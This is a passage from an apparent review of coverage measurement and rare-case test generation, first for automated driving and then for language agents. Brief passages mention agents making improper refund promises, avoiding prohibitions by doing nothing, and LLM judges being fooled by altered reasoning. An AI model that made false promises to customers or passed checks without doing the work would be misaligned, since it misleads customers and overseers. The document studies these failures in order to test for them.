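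The assumption is less reliable for driving. A conventional program with the altitude fault will usually fail whenever both conditions hold, but a driving system might fail on a rainy night only when a van cuts in at a particular distance, so a single test combining "rain" and "night" could easily pass. The NIST studies also predate the neural networks in today's driving systems, so they can't show whether those networks' failures depend on so few conditions.

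### Testing every combination in aviation

In aviation, the EU's safety agency expects tests to cover the whole ODD of a system that uses machine learning. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as requiring tests of every relevant combination. They tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

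Dividing the five variables, such as relative altitude and time until the aircraft are closest, into ranges gave 55,296,000 combinations. Holding two variables constant reduced this to 192,000. Existing simulation data with 1.97 million rows covered only 6,455 of these (3.36%), an average of about 300 rows per combination covered.

Stefani and colleagues then used physics to remove combinations that could not lead to a near collision. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can close a gap of at most 533 feet in ten seconds. They counted anything within 100 feet as a near collision, so they removed combinations with an altitude difference above 633 feet ten seconds before the closest approach. They also removed combinations in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2.62%.

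The low figure is not surprising, because nobody had designed the earlier simulations for coverage. The more useful result is a list of every missing combination, which engineers can turn into new tests. Stefani and colleagues describe the aircraft moving apart as non-critical, but a wrong instruction from VerticalCAS could turn them towards each other, and the reduced set of tests would not detect that.

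Driving testers can also remove combinations, but often with less certainty, because a combination may be unlikely without being physically impossible. For example, de Gelder and colleagues point out that cut-ins are far less likely on a single-lane road.

### Weighting values by how common they are

Within a category, testers still have to choose speeds and distances. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, divide each parameter's range into intervals and test one value from each. The test's contribution to coverage is the share of real traffic in its interval:

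coverage of the interval from a to b = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

Here f is the probability density, which describes how common each value is. If 60% of the cars that cut in front of the robotaxi do so at 30 to 40 km/h and another 30% at 40 to 50 km/h, tests at 35 and 45 km/h cover the speeds of 90% of cut-ins.

A clustering algorithm chooses the test values so that real values lie as close to them as possible. Weissensteiner and Stettinger applied it to two scenarios at one junction, using recorded speeds, headings, positions and timings. For the same precision, it needed 83% fewer tests in one scenario and 76% fewer in the other than a method that assumed all values were equally likely.

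Under this definition, a tester could report 100% coverage by running a single test at 40 km/h and letting it represent every possible speed. Weissensteiner and Stettinger therefore also measure how widely the real values vary within each interval. In a simplified example, they set the required coverage at 1 − 1/(250r + 10), where r is larger for wider intervals. Dividing a range into 50 equal intervals gives r = 0.02, so the tests must cover at least 93.3%. They call r the "residual risk", but it measures the uncertainty from testing one value per interval, not the risk of a crash.

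Testing rare values also adds little to measured coverage when values are weighted by frequency. Weissensteiner and Stettinger suggest 99.73% as a possible threshold, which would leave out about one encounter in 370. If a robotaxi fleet met 1,000 cut-ins a day, two or three would be outside the tested range, possibly including the closest and fastest. Testers have to weight these cases by risk as well as frequency to give them more attention.

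*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* identifies another limit in an earlier version of the method. That version considered each parameter separately, so tests could cover high speeds and short distances without ever combining them. The 2024 example partly addresses this in one of its two scenarios, where it considers two closely related parameters, heading and lane position, together.

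### Using a model to label the recordings

Most of these measures need labeled recordings. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) reports that a person takes 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene lasting a few seconds. The researchers, from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, trained a small model to do it in 7.3 seconds.

The SCOUT study used 90,000 scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles and 68 types of conflict from a US study of human drivers, such as one car turning across another's path. The researchers first trained a large vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes and used it to label another 80,000. A small model, SCOUT, then learned to predict those labels from data that the vehicle's software had already computed from its sensor readings.

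On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1. The paper calls the reference labels human annotations, but a mostly automated tool produced them, so the scores partly measure agreement between machines. The paper also reports results for four groups of conflicts rather than for each of the 68 types, so poor performance on a rare type might not show.

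Errors on rare types matter most for coverage. If a model mislabeled one scene in 1,000 as containing a certain conflict, it would produce about 90 false examples in 90,000 scenes even if the conflict had never happened. With n = 10, the tag formula would count that type as fully covered. A person should therefore check the examples in the rarest categories, which is practical because there are few of them.

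When testers find a gap, they can generate the missing situation instead of waiting for it to occur on the road. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows one such scene, which Nuro generated from a written description. A generated scene raises coverage immediately, but its value as a test depends on how realistic it is.

### What 100% can leave out

A coverage percentage depends on the list it is measured against. Developers can raise tag coverage by merging rare categories into common ones, without running another test. Adding rare categories lowers it, even though the longer list may describe the recordings more fully. Two companies' percentages are therefore comparable only if they use the same categories, tags and n.

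There is also no agreed threshold for coverage. De Gelder and colleagues leave suitable values to future work and note that 100% may be neither achievable nor necessary. ISO's standard 34505 (2025) is about evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases, and includes coverage of the system's requirements and its operational domain. Most of its clauses set requirements, but ISO gives only recommendations on evaluating coverage after the tests.

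Even with a good list, a combination may count as covered after just one easy example. Stefani and colleagues' method, for instance, requires only one data point per combination. They point out that this shows that someone tested the combination, but not that the system behaved correctly. Drawing on older software testing research, they add that running faulty code reveals the fault only if the fault disturbs the program's internal state and that disturbance reaches an output testers can see.

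A higher n helps only if the examples differ in difficulty. Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into the road in the rain. If the pedestrian is 60 metres away, the car can stop in time by braking at a gentle 1.6 m/s². At 15 metres it has to brake at 6.4 m/s², even if it reacts instantly. Both tests count equally towards "pedestrian crossing" with the tag "rain", so ten tests at 60 metres would fully cover that combination at n = 10. Testers can prevent this by recording how hard the car must brake in each scenario and requiring some difficult cases in every combination.

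## Measuring coverage for language agents

Agent testers have no shared list of scenario categories or tags, whereas driving testers can take categories from recorded traffic and tags from an ISO standard. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), no widely accepted standard exists for deciding when a suite tests an agent thoroughly enough, so teams make their own judgements, for example by grouping similar customer queries or setting an acceptable failure rate. Most published coverage figures for agents are based on either a taxonomy of human jobs or the agent's own tools, rules and possible paths.

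### Mapping benchmarks to jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the work people do in them. The paper builds two taxonomies from O*NET. The domain taxonomy divides work into 23 job families, such as management and legal work, and then into occupations and individual tasks. The skill taxonomy divides work by type of activity, from four broad groups down to 41 activities such as "getting information".

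A language model, GPT-5, did the mapping. It received each benchmark task along with the taxonomy and listed every branch the task belonged to, so one task could count towards several branches. To limit the cost, Wang and colleagues sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five tasks until new batches added almost nothing to coverage. This left 10,288 tasks. Coverage is then:

coverage = branches with at least one task / all branches in the taxonomy

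Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domain taxonomy and 85.4% of the skill taxonomy. Skill coverage is higher because a task from one narrow occupation can use several general skills. Many O*NET skills also apply to both digital and physical work, so computer tasks can cover them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Domain coverage | Skill coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (work products from 44 occupations) | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
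| GAIA (questions for general assistants) | 466 | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| CRMArena (customer relationship management) | 1,170 | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench (software issues) | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |

OpenAI's GDPval is the broadest single suite, although GAIA matches its domain coverage. WebShop has more than 50 times as many tasks as GDPval but covers far less.

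The benchmarks also concentrate on a few of the branches they cover. Most of the effort goes into computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management and 0.3% involve legal work. The most commonly tested skills are "getting information" and "working with computers". The benchmarks rarely test interacting with other people, which is most of what the refund agent does. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers favour work that is easy to describe and to check automatically. The coverage percentages don't show this imbalance, because a branch counts as covered if it has a single task.

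The mapping also contains errors. The model gave no valid branch for about 9% of tasks in the domain taxonomy and 4.5% in the skill taxonomy. Wang and colleagues give two different accounts of their manual check of the rest. In the main text, two people checked 90 tasks, and their agreement with the model was 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. In the appendix, three people checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement was 92% and 93%. In both accounts, the human and model labels differed on roughly one task in ten, usually because the task was vague. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could be media work or programming. This error rate is too low to account for the dominance of computing, but it is much larger than the 0.3% share for legal work, so the true legal share could be several times higher or close to zero.

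### How the level of detail changes the figure

The domain figure of 56.5% matches 13 of the 23 job families, and the skill figure of 85.4% matches 35 of the 41 activities. A finer list would give different percentages for the same suite. For example, GDPval's 47.8% corresponds to 11 job families, but its 44 occupations are only about 6% of the taxonomy's 743 occupations that involve computer use.

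In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in claims that an agent works across many situations. One study bases this claim on moving objects around different rooms, and another on web tasks in travel, information services and shopping. Zhang and colleagues propose a common hierarchy based on North American industry codes. Developers would have to state where their agent belongs in it, such as "web, travel, ticket booking". This would make claims easier to compare, although someone would still have to choose which level of the hierarchy to count at.

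A job taxonomy is also of little use for judging tests of a narrow agent. An excellent suite for the refund agent might cover only one of 23 job families (4.3%), and the shop would have no reason to raise that figure. The taxonomy is more useful for a benchmark meant to represent work in general, because an empty branch is then a real gap.

A filled branch is weaker evidence. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) point out that a benchmark can sample a small part of an occupation and still be named after the whole profession. They used clustering and human review of O*NET's task statements to derive 18 activities that occur in many occupations, such as record-keeping, troubleshooting and advising. They also want benchmark developers to report what each task should produce and which part of that output they score.

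Those two can differ considerably. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the agent has to write a script that uploads a file of users. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty, correctly formatted file in the right place. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts: one uploaded invented users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed the six tests but failed an added check that compared the uploaded rows with the original file. Hua and colleagues then examined all 25 public tasks of this type and found that the tests for 13 of them would accept altered data.

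The shop would have the same problem if a test checked that the agent had issued a refund but not the amount or which order it was for. The test would still count as covering refunds in any taxonomy.

### Counting tools, paths and limits

The second kind of list comes from the agent itself. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines five coverage measures, shown here with invented results for the refund agent.

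| Measure | Calculation | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Tools called at least once / tools available | No test leads to a handover: 3/4 = 75% |
| Decision path | Different sequences of actions and tool calls seen / estimated number possible | 40/52 = 77% |
| State | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of different states seen and λ the number expected | 50 seen, 50 expected: 63% |
| Boundary | Parameters tested at their extreme values / all parameters with such values | Refund amounts tested, addresses not: 1/2 = 50% |
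| Model | Language models tested / models the agent should support | 1/1 = 100% |

Tool coverage is measured against a short, known list of tools, so testers can reach 100%. However, it doesn't measure how the agent uses each tool, so one €5 refund counts as much as 100 varied refunds. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and offers boundary coverage to measure the variety of inputs. For the refund agent, boundary tests would include refunds of one cent and exactly €100. The shop should also test a request for €101 to see what the agent tells the customer when the software blocks the refund.

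Path coverage is harder to calculate because nobody knows how many paths are possible. If the developer has drawn up a fixed graph of steps, software can list the paths up to a certain length. Otherwise, Bhardwaj borrows an estimate that ecologists use for the number of species:

estimated paths = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If the refund agent's tests produce 40 paths, of which 12 occur once and 6 occur twice, the estimate is 40 + 144/12 = 52. If the next test produces a new path, the estimate rises to about 55 and coverage falls from 77% to 74%. The fall is reasonable, because another new path suggests that more remain, but a team with a coverage target might see it as a setback.

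State coverage depends on λ, a number the tester chooses. The same 50 states give 63% coverage when λ is 50 but 39% when λ is 100. Bhardwaj notes that testers need test results to set λ. They could still use the measure to track one agent over time if λ stays fixed, but they can't use it to fairly compare two agents with different values of λ.

Bhardwaj multiplies the five measures and takes the fifth root, so a zero in any of them makes the combined score zero. For the refund agent this gives 71%, which is less useful to the shop than the separate results, because the shop can act on "no test leads to a handover" straight away.

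There is little evidence yet that test suites with higher coverage of this kind find more faults. Bhardwaj proposes that they do and cites an experiment as confirmation, but that experiment reports token counts, costs and response times, and doesn't compare the faults found by suites with different coverage. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) provides better evidence from a related problem. It measures how well tests address the requirements in a prompt, and test generation guided by this measure found over 30% more faults than generation guided by ordinary code coverage. However, the faults were in code that models had written from the prompts, so the result may not apply to an agent that talks to customers.

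### Testing declared tools and policies

Structural coverage is most useful when the developer has declared what the agent may and may not do. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) represents a system as a graph of agents and tools. It measures whether tests exercise each reachable agent, each permitted connection to a tool, each forbidden connection and each route by which one agent delegates work to another.

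Suppose the shop adds a reception agent that looks up orders and passes refund requests to the refund agent, but must not issue refunds itself. The graph then has two agents, five permitted tool connections (one for reception and four for the refund agent), one forbidden connection and one delegation route, so full coverage means exercising all nine items. A conversation tests the forbidden connection only if the simulated customer presses the reception agent for a refund.

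Real test suites often leave such items out. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined points in the ordinary program code around the language model where the next step depends on the model's output. Tests exercised every outcome at 63 of 165 points that handle tool actions (38%) and at 15 of 30 points that apply a policy (50%). Coverage was probably higher for policies because a test can replace the policy check with a fixed answer, such as "refused", and see what the code does next. Gaps were larger where a test had to recreate a changing situation or where the possible values were open-ended.

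Tests with fixed answers are easy to run and worth having, but they check only the code. They can show that the shop's software blocks a €101 refund, but the shop needs full conversations to find out whether the agent would promise the money anyway.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) goes further by linking coverage to the checks that decide whether a conversation passes. The Salesforce benchmark has 555 tasks in nine business domains, with 122 tools and a simulated user, and organises coverage at four levels.

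| Level | Meaning | Refund agent equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A shared set of records and tools | The online shop |
| Capability | A tag for a kind of work, which the agent never sees | Refunds |
| Scenario | A customer with a goal and a point at which to stop, plus the starting records | A customer wants €60 back for a cracked lamp |
| Executable contract | The checks a program applies to the conversation and the final records | One €60 refund on the right order, after a lookup, with nothing else changed |

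The benchmark has 36 capability tags, and 133 tasks have more than one. Like driving tags, these tags can't show that a category is missing. The paper also reports "scored coverage", which is the share of tasks that received a valid grade and doesn't measure how much of the real world the tasks represent.

Each contract contains only the checks that matter for its task, and the agent has to pass all of them. Of the 555 tasks, 529 require particular tool calls, 164 require them in a certain order and 107 forbid particular calls. In one conversation, an agent processed the same $15.50 purchase twice. Its messages, its tool calls and the order of those calls all passed. The mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. Banerjee and colleagues analysed four systems in this way and found that grading the replies alone would have overstated success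 by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

A check that an agent doesn't use a forbidden tool is meaningful only if the agent could have used it. Banerjee and colleagues therefore confirmed that the tool exists in the relevant domain for all 206 such prohibitions. But their standard agent has access to only some of the tools at each turn, so it may pass because the forbidden one was unavailable. An agent can also respect a prohibition by doing nothing. On tasks with prohibitions, the 16 systems respected them in 91.2% of runs but passed every check in only 66.8%.

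The coverage methods used in driving tests also work for an agent's declared tools and policies. The list is finite, and recording is easier because software can log every tool call exactly, whereas driving testers have to identify a cut-in from sensor data. The methods work less well for what the agent says. An agent can misstate a return deadline without calling a tool, so the error can go undetected even in a suite with full tool coverage.

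### Tag coverage for the refund agent

The tag-coverage formula from driving can combine customer requests with other conditions. The refund agent's ODD has five request types. Suppose the shop chooses six tags and counts its tests as follows, where one test can count in several columns.

| | German | English | Annoyed | Two orders | Old courier status | Over ten messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
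| Late parcel | 30 | 25 | 20 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Missing parcel | 18 | 15 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Damaged goods | 12 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Return | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Address change | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

If one test is enough to fill a cell (n = 1), 27 of the 30 cells are full and coverage is 90%. If the shop wants five tests in each cell, coverage drops to 77%.

The three empty cells are the most useful part of the result. When a customer with two orders wants to change the address on one, there is an obvious risk that the agent could change the wrong one. The shop can write a test for this the same day.

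Now suppose the shop finds in its chat records that some customers received the wrong item. It adds this as a sixth request type, for which it has no tests. Coverage drops to 75% (27 of 36 cells), although no test has changed and the shop now knows more about its customers. Merging "damaged goods" with "return" in the original list would instead raise coverage to 96% (23 of 24 cells). A coverage target could therefore discourage a team from improving its list. The shop can avoid this by publishing the list with every percentage and recalculating older results whenever the list changes.

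Some tags also depend on the agent, which makes them less stable than most driving tags. A robotaxi's driving doesn't affect whether it rains, but a conversation may pass ten messages only because the agent asks unnecessary questions. If a new version handles late parcels in six messages, the tests will stop filling the cell for long conversations about late parcels, and coverage will fall because the agent has improved. Whether a customer becomes annoyed during the conversation can also depend on the agent. Testers should calculate coverage from conditions they set beforehand, such as the language or the number of orders, and report tags that depend on the agent separately.

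With these changes, the formula works for agents. It shows which listed combinations the shop has never tried, but a full cell is only weak evidence that the tests in it are enough.

### Judging coverage by permitted paths

Two messages can belong in the same cell, such as English requests about damaged goods, and still lead to very different conversations. One customer writes, "My lamp arrived cracked, can I have my money back?" Another writes, "My lamp arrived cracked, and your colleague said yesterday that I could keep it and still get a refund." The first request needs a lookup and a refund, while the second also requires the agent to deal with a promise that the colleague may not have made.

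Testers who try only a few examples from each class of inputs assume that the system treats the whole class alike. Richard and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for agents, whose possible paths multiply quickly as tasks get longer. Results can also vary when an agent repeats the same task. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest-scoring system on CRM-Agent-Bench, passed 480 of the 555 tasks in each of two consecutive rounds, but 30 tasks had different results between rounds.

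Driving testers can measure a scenario's difficulty in advance from how hard the car has to brake, but nobody has an equivalent scale for how difficult a customer's message is to handle.

Richard and colleagues conclude that testers should define and sample classes of permitted trajectories, where a trajectory is the whole course of an agent's run, including its tool calls and their effects. Limits on safety, efficiency, the order of steps and changes to the records determine which trajectories are permitted. For a damaged item, the refund agent might have five classes:

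| Situation | Permitted course |
|---|---|
| Valid claim of €100 or less | Look up the order, confirm with the customer, refund once |
| Valid claim above €100 | Look up the order, issue no refund, hand over |
| Failed identity check | Reveal nothing about the order, hand over |
| Open payment dispute | Look up the order, issue no refund, hand over |
| Error from the refund tool | Check whether the refund went through before trying again |

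Suppose all ten of the shop's English tests about damaged goods involve a cheap item, a verified customer and a working refund tool. Their cell in the tag table is full, but they exercise only one of the five classes. Four more tests, one for each remaining class, would probably reveal more than another 40 like the first ten.

A class has to allow for harmless differences, such as whether the agent asks for a photo before or after it looks up the order. The contracts in CRM-Agent-Bench do this by permitting other tool calls between the required ones, unless the task forbids them.

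This approach still depends on a list, which may be incomplete. Richard and colleagues propose borrowing the ODD from driving, so that testers declare the conditions the system will operate in and sample them systematically. They warn that military command is harder to describe in advance than roads and weather, partly because an adversary is trying to defeat the system. A shop faces a smaller version of this problem, since people who commit refund fraud will change their methods once the agent learns to refuse the old ones.

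Testers also have to decide which class each conversation belongs to. A program can recognise a second refund, but recognising an improper promise requires interpreting the text, so testers often use another language model to judge it. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which no language-model judge performed well on every type of task. In another, changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

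*Skill Coverage* takes two precautions against such errors. The model must base each label on concrete evidence, such as a tool call or a changed file, and two people first label a sample independently to see whether the instructions produce consistent answers. The model labels the remaining runs only after its labels agree well enough with theirs. The shop could do the same for promises by having two employees mark them in a few hundred test conversations. If the employees often disagree, the shop needs a clearer definition of a promise before it can trust a model to count them.

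## Generating rare and dangerous test cases

One easy example is enough to fill a cell in a coverage table. To find the difficult cases, driving engineers use five main methods.

| Method | What goes in | What guides the choice | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard lists and crash reports | Expert knowledge, records of past crashes | Judgement about severity and frequency | Situations to rebuild in the simulator |
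| Mining near-misses | Recorded driving | A measure of danger, such as time to collision | Real moments that nearly went wrong |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator, a starting situation, a model of normal behaviour | Closeness to a collision, and how likely each step is | Likely paths to a collision |
| Learned adversarial traffic | A model of ordinary traffic | Training that teaches simulated drivers when to act dangerously | Mostly normal traffic with occasional dangerous manoeuvres |
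| Scenarios written by language models | A description of the system and its operating conditions | Simulation results and criticism from a second model | New scenarios in a format the simulator can run |

### Hazard lists and crash reports

The simplest method is to ask experts what could go wrong. For the robotaxi, they might list children running out between parked vans, cyclists in its blind spots and glare from a low sun. Engineers rank these hazards and build the most serious ones in the simulator.

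Crash reports add events that the experts may not have thought of. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) used a US government database of 2,538 crashes, each with a written summary and a sketch. The language model GPT-4o mini turned these into structured descriptions of the weather, road, vehicles and traffic violations. Other software converted the descriptions into simulations and varied details such as speed and position to produce 2,000 versions of each crash. In 50 cases checked against descriptions written by hand, the model was right about the weather and road every time, and about the vehicles and violations 97% to 98% of the time.

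Crash reports often leave out details, so the software fills the gaps with default values. If a report gives no speed, the software uses 10 m/s. If the other vehicle's direction is missing, the software sets it to oncoming, the most dangerous option. The 2,000 versions are therefore useful tests, but they don't represent how such crashes usually happen.

The traffic violations from the original reports occurred again when Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove in these simulations. This shows that the reconstructions work, but not necessarily that Autoware drives badly. In one case, the simulation forced a vehicle into the junction because the report described a brake failure.

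A crash database also reflects the mistakes of human drivers. In one report, a driver fell asleep and drifted across the centre line. The robotaxi needs to cope with drivers like that, but it will make different mistakes itself, such as taking a reflection for a pedestrian.

### Mining recordings for near-misses

Near-misses are more common than crashes, although Safa and colleagues note that the two together make up only a tiny fraction of recorded driving. Software can find near-misses by calculating the time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. If the robotaxi is 20 metres behind a van and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is two seconds. Testers could extract every moment when the time to collision falls below, say, 1.5 seconds and rebuild it in the simulator.

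*Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) lists several indirect measures of accident risk, including time to collision and how hard a car would have to brake. Testers need more than one of these measures. For example, time to collision is undefined for a lorry driving alongside the robotaxi, 30 centimetres away, because the gap isn't closing.

Testers can also search recordings for conditions they consider risky, whether or not anything nearly went wrong. Hüger (2026) does this in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* to choose images for testing pedestrian-detection software. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, and a "slice" is a group of images that share a risk, such as darkness or a pedestrian partly hidden by a vehicle. A language model suggested slices, and Hüger kept six that simple software could recognise.

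Each slice has a weight based on how serious it would be to miss a pedestrian, how often the condition occurs, how hard it makes detection and how likely people are to trust the system too much. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices. For example, an image with a partly hidden pedestrian (0.23), a small or distant pedestrian (0.15) and a crowd (0.08) scores 0.46.

Hüger selected the 200 highest-scoring images from a set of 1,000. Of these, 98.5% revealed a "critical failure", compared with 34.0% of 200 images chosen at random.

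Much of this difference comes from the definition of a critical failure, which requires a missed pedestrian in an image that belongs to at least one slice. Of the 1,000 images, 634 had a risk score of zero and so could not count as critical failures. Even if the detector missed someone in every image, a random sample would have an average critical failure rate of only about 37%, while all 200 of the highest-scoring images could count. The detector, a very small model, missed a larger share of the pedestrians in the random images (95.5%) than in the selected ones (87.3%).

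The experiment shows that risk ranking can direct a limited number of checks towards failures in the listed conditions, but not that the selected images cover those conditions. Partly hidden pedestrians appeared in 61% of the selected images, compared with 15% of the random ones, but the full set had only two night images and three with glare, and the selection included none of the glare images. The method also could not reliably find every image with a small pedestrian, because it relied on the detector's own output and could not apply that label if the detector detected nobody. Hüger acknowledges these limits and recommends reporting poorly covered slices alongside the results.

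### Searching for a collision

Adaptive stress testing treats the rest of the traffic as an opponent and uses a learning algorithm to find moves that make the system fail, so it doesn't need a recording of anything going wrong. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) look for the most likely path to a failure, because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the robotaxi's lane too late for any driving system to avoid it.

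Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at about 40 km/h. At each step, the algorithm chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and what errors occur in the car's sensor readings. It then receives a score:

- Every step before the end costs log(1 + M), where M measures how far the chosen action is from what the pedestrian and sensors would normally do.
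- A collision ends the run at no further cost.
- A run without a collision costs another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end.

A run that ends with the pedestrian two metres from the car therefore scores about −12,000, and one that ends five metres away about −15,000. This difference guides the algorithm towards a collision before it has caused one. Once it can cause collisions, it improves its score by making the pedestrian's behaviour and the sensor errors more ordinary.

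Koren and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, with a tree search in three situations. In all three, deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely to happen. In two of them, it also needed less than 1% as many simulation steps, including one where it needed 800,000 instead of 491 million.

Only one of the three situations revealed a defect in the car. It did not respond to pedestrians until they stepped into the road, which left it too little time to brake. The developers would need to make it respond to pedestrians on the pavement too. Koren and colleagues had knowingly chosen a simple driving model with this weakness. In the other two situations, the pedestrian was to blame. The search could exclude such cases by counting only collisions that are the car's fault, but someone would first have to define fault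 precisely enough for software to assess it.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the score that guides the search, it found a wider range of failures. Without such a change, a search could produce 1,000 collisions that all come from the same fault.

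### Simulated drivers that learn to be dangerous

A test can also place the robotaxi in ordinary traffic and make the other drivers dangerous only now and then. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) trains simulated drivers to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which one to make, and to drive normally the rest of the time. The paper reports that this greatly reduces the distance a car has to drive in simulation, which would otherwise be hundreds of millions of miles, and still gives an unbiased estimate of its safety.

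In *Learning from Risk*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to control how dangerous the generated test cases are. A separate traffic model first learns vehicle movements from recorded traffic, including the highD motorway recordings that de Gelder and colleagues used. The language model then uses a description of a scene to set how strongly to favour features such as a short time to collision or a small sideways gap. Because the traffic model generates the movements, they stay close to what real vehicles can do.

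### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can also write whole scenarios. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, tested this on a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One model writes room layouts, a second criticises them, and the first revises them. The simulator then runs each layout 50 times.

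If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, crashes more than 24 times or visits fewer than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes similar layouts. Otherwise, the model receives a summary of recent layouts and has to write something different. Without that summary, small language models tend to repeat a few themes.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of the language model's layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot completed about 80% of its runs on the random layouts. On the language model's layouts, it completed fewer runs and had more collisions. The random layouts included one extremely difficult case by chance, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods together. They did not compare the language model with a search method such as adaptive stress testing.

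The simulator is essential because the language model is unreliable at predicting how hard its own layouts are. The model described one layout as having obstacles that block the most direct routes, but the robot completed it without a collision in 50 runs.

### Why search works well in driving

Driving tests measure how close the car came to failing, even when it passes. If a robotaxi passes three tests with shortest times to collision of 3.0, 1.8 and 0.9 seconds, the search can develop the 0.9-second test further because it came closest to a crash. If the tests recorded only passes and failures, the search would have to continue with almost no guidance until it happened to cause a crash.

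Physics also narrows the search, because the simulator can automatically rule out impossible scenarios, such as a pedestrian who accelerates from standing to 40 km/h in half a second. Recorded traffic shows which of the physically possible scenarios are common and which are rare.

### Turning failures into a real-world rate

Because all of these methods produce more failures than normal use would, their results need reweighting. Importance sampling weights each test by how common its situation is in reality compared with the test suite:

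estimated failure rate = (1/N) × [sum over all tests i of I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) / f*(xᵢ)]

Here N is the number of tests, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it passes. The term f(xᵢ) is how likely situation xᵢ is in real use, and f*(xᵢ) is how likely the testers were to choose it. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) uses this method to estimate crash rates with fewer tests.

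Suppose one in 1,000 of the refund agent's customers says that a colleague has already promised a refund. The shop includes this claim in half of its 10,000 tests. The agent fails 10% of the tests with the claim and 0.1% of those without it.

| | Claim of a promise | No such claim |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real conversations | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of tests | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 | 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 |
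| Failures | 500 of 5,000 | 5 of 5,000 |
| Weighted failures | 1.00 | 9.99 |

The raw failure rate is 505 out of 10,000, or 5.05%. The weighted rate is 10.99 out of 10,000, or about 0.11%.

Although 500 of the 505 failures involve a claimed promise, the five from ordinary conversations account for 91% of the estimated overall failure rate. Two more failures in ordinary conversations would raise the estimate to 0.15%. Running 10,000 tests in realistic proportions would give the shop a more precise overall rate, but only about ten of them would include a claimed promise, too few to measure how the agent handles such claims. Oversampling a rare condition improves the overall estimate when that condition causes most of the failures in real use, as near-collisions do in driving.

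The correction has several requirements. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) specifies that the tests and real use must cover the same range of situations, because no weight can correct for a situation that testers never run. The real frequencies must also be right. If customers claimed a promise in one conversation in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the real failure rate would be about 0.20%. The 5,000 tests with the claim must also resemble real conversations in which customers make it. If the shop used only the most persuasive wording it could find, the 10% would be too high.

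Driving researchers can often meet these requirements because they have good records of traffic and crashes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes simulated traffic that reproduces the real rate, types and severity of crashes, although human drivers may behave differently around automated vehicles. Even in driving, the correction does not work for some methods, such as adaptive stress testing, which looks for likely failures instead of sampling situations with known probabilities. The failures it finds therefore cannot simply be weighted and added up.

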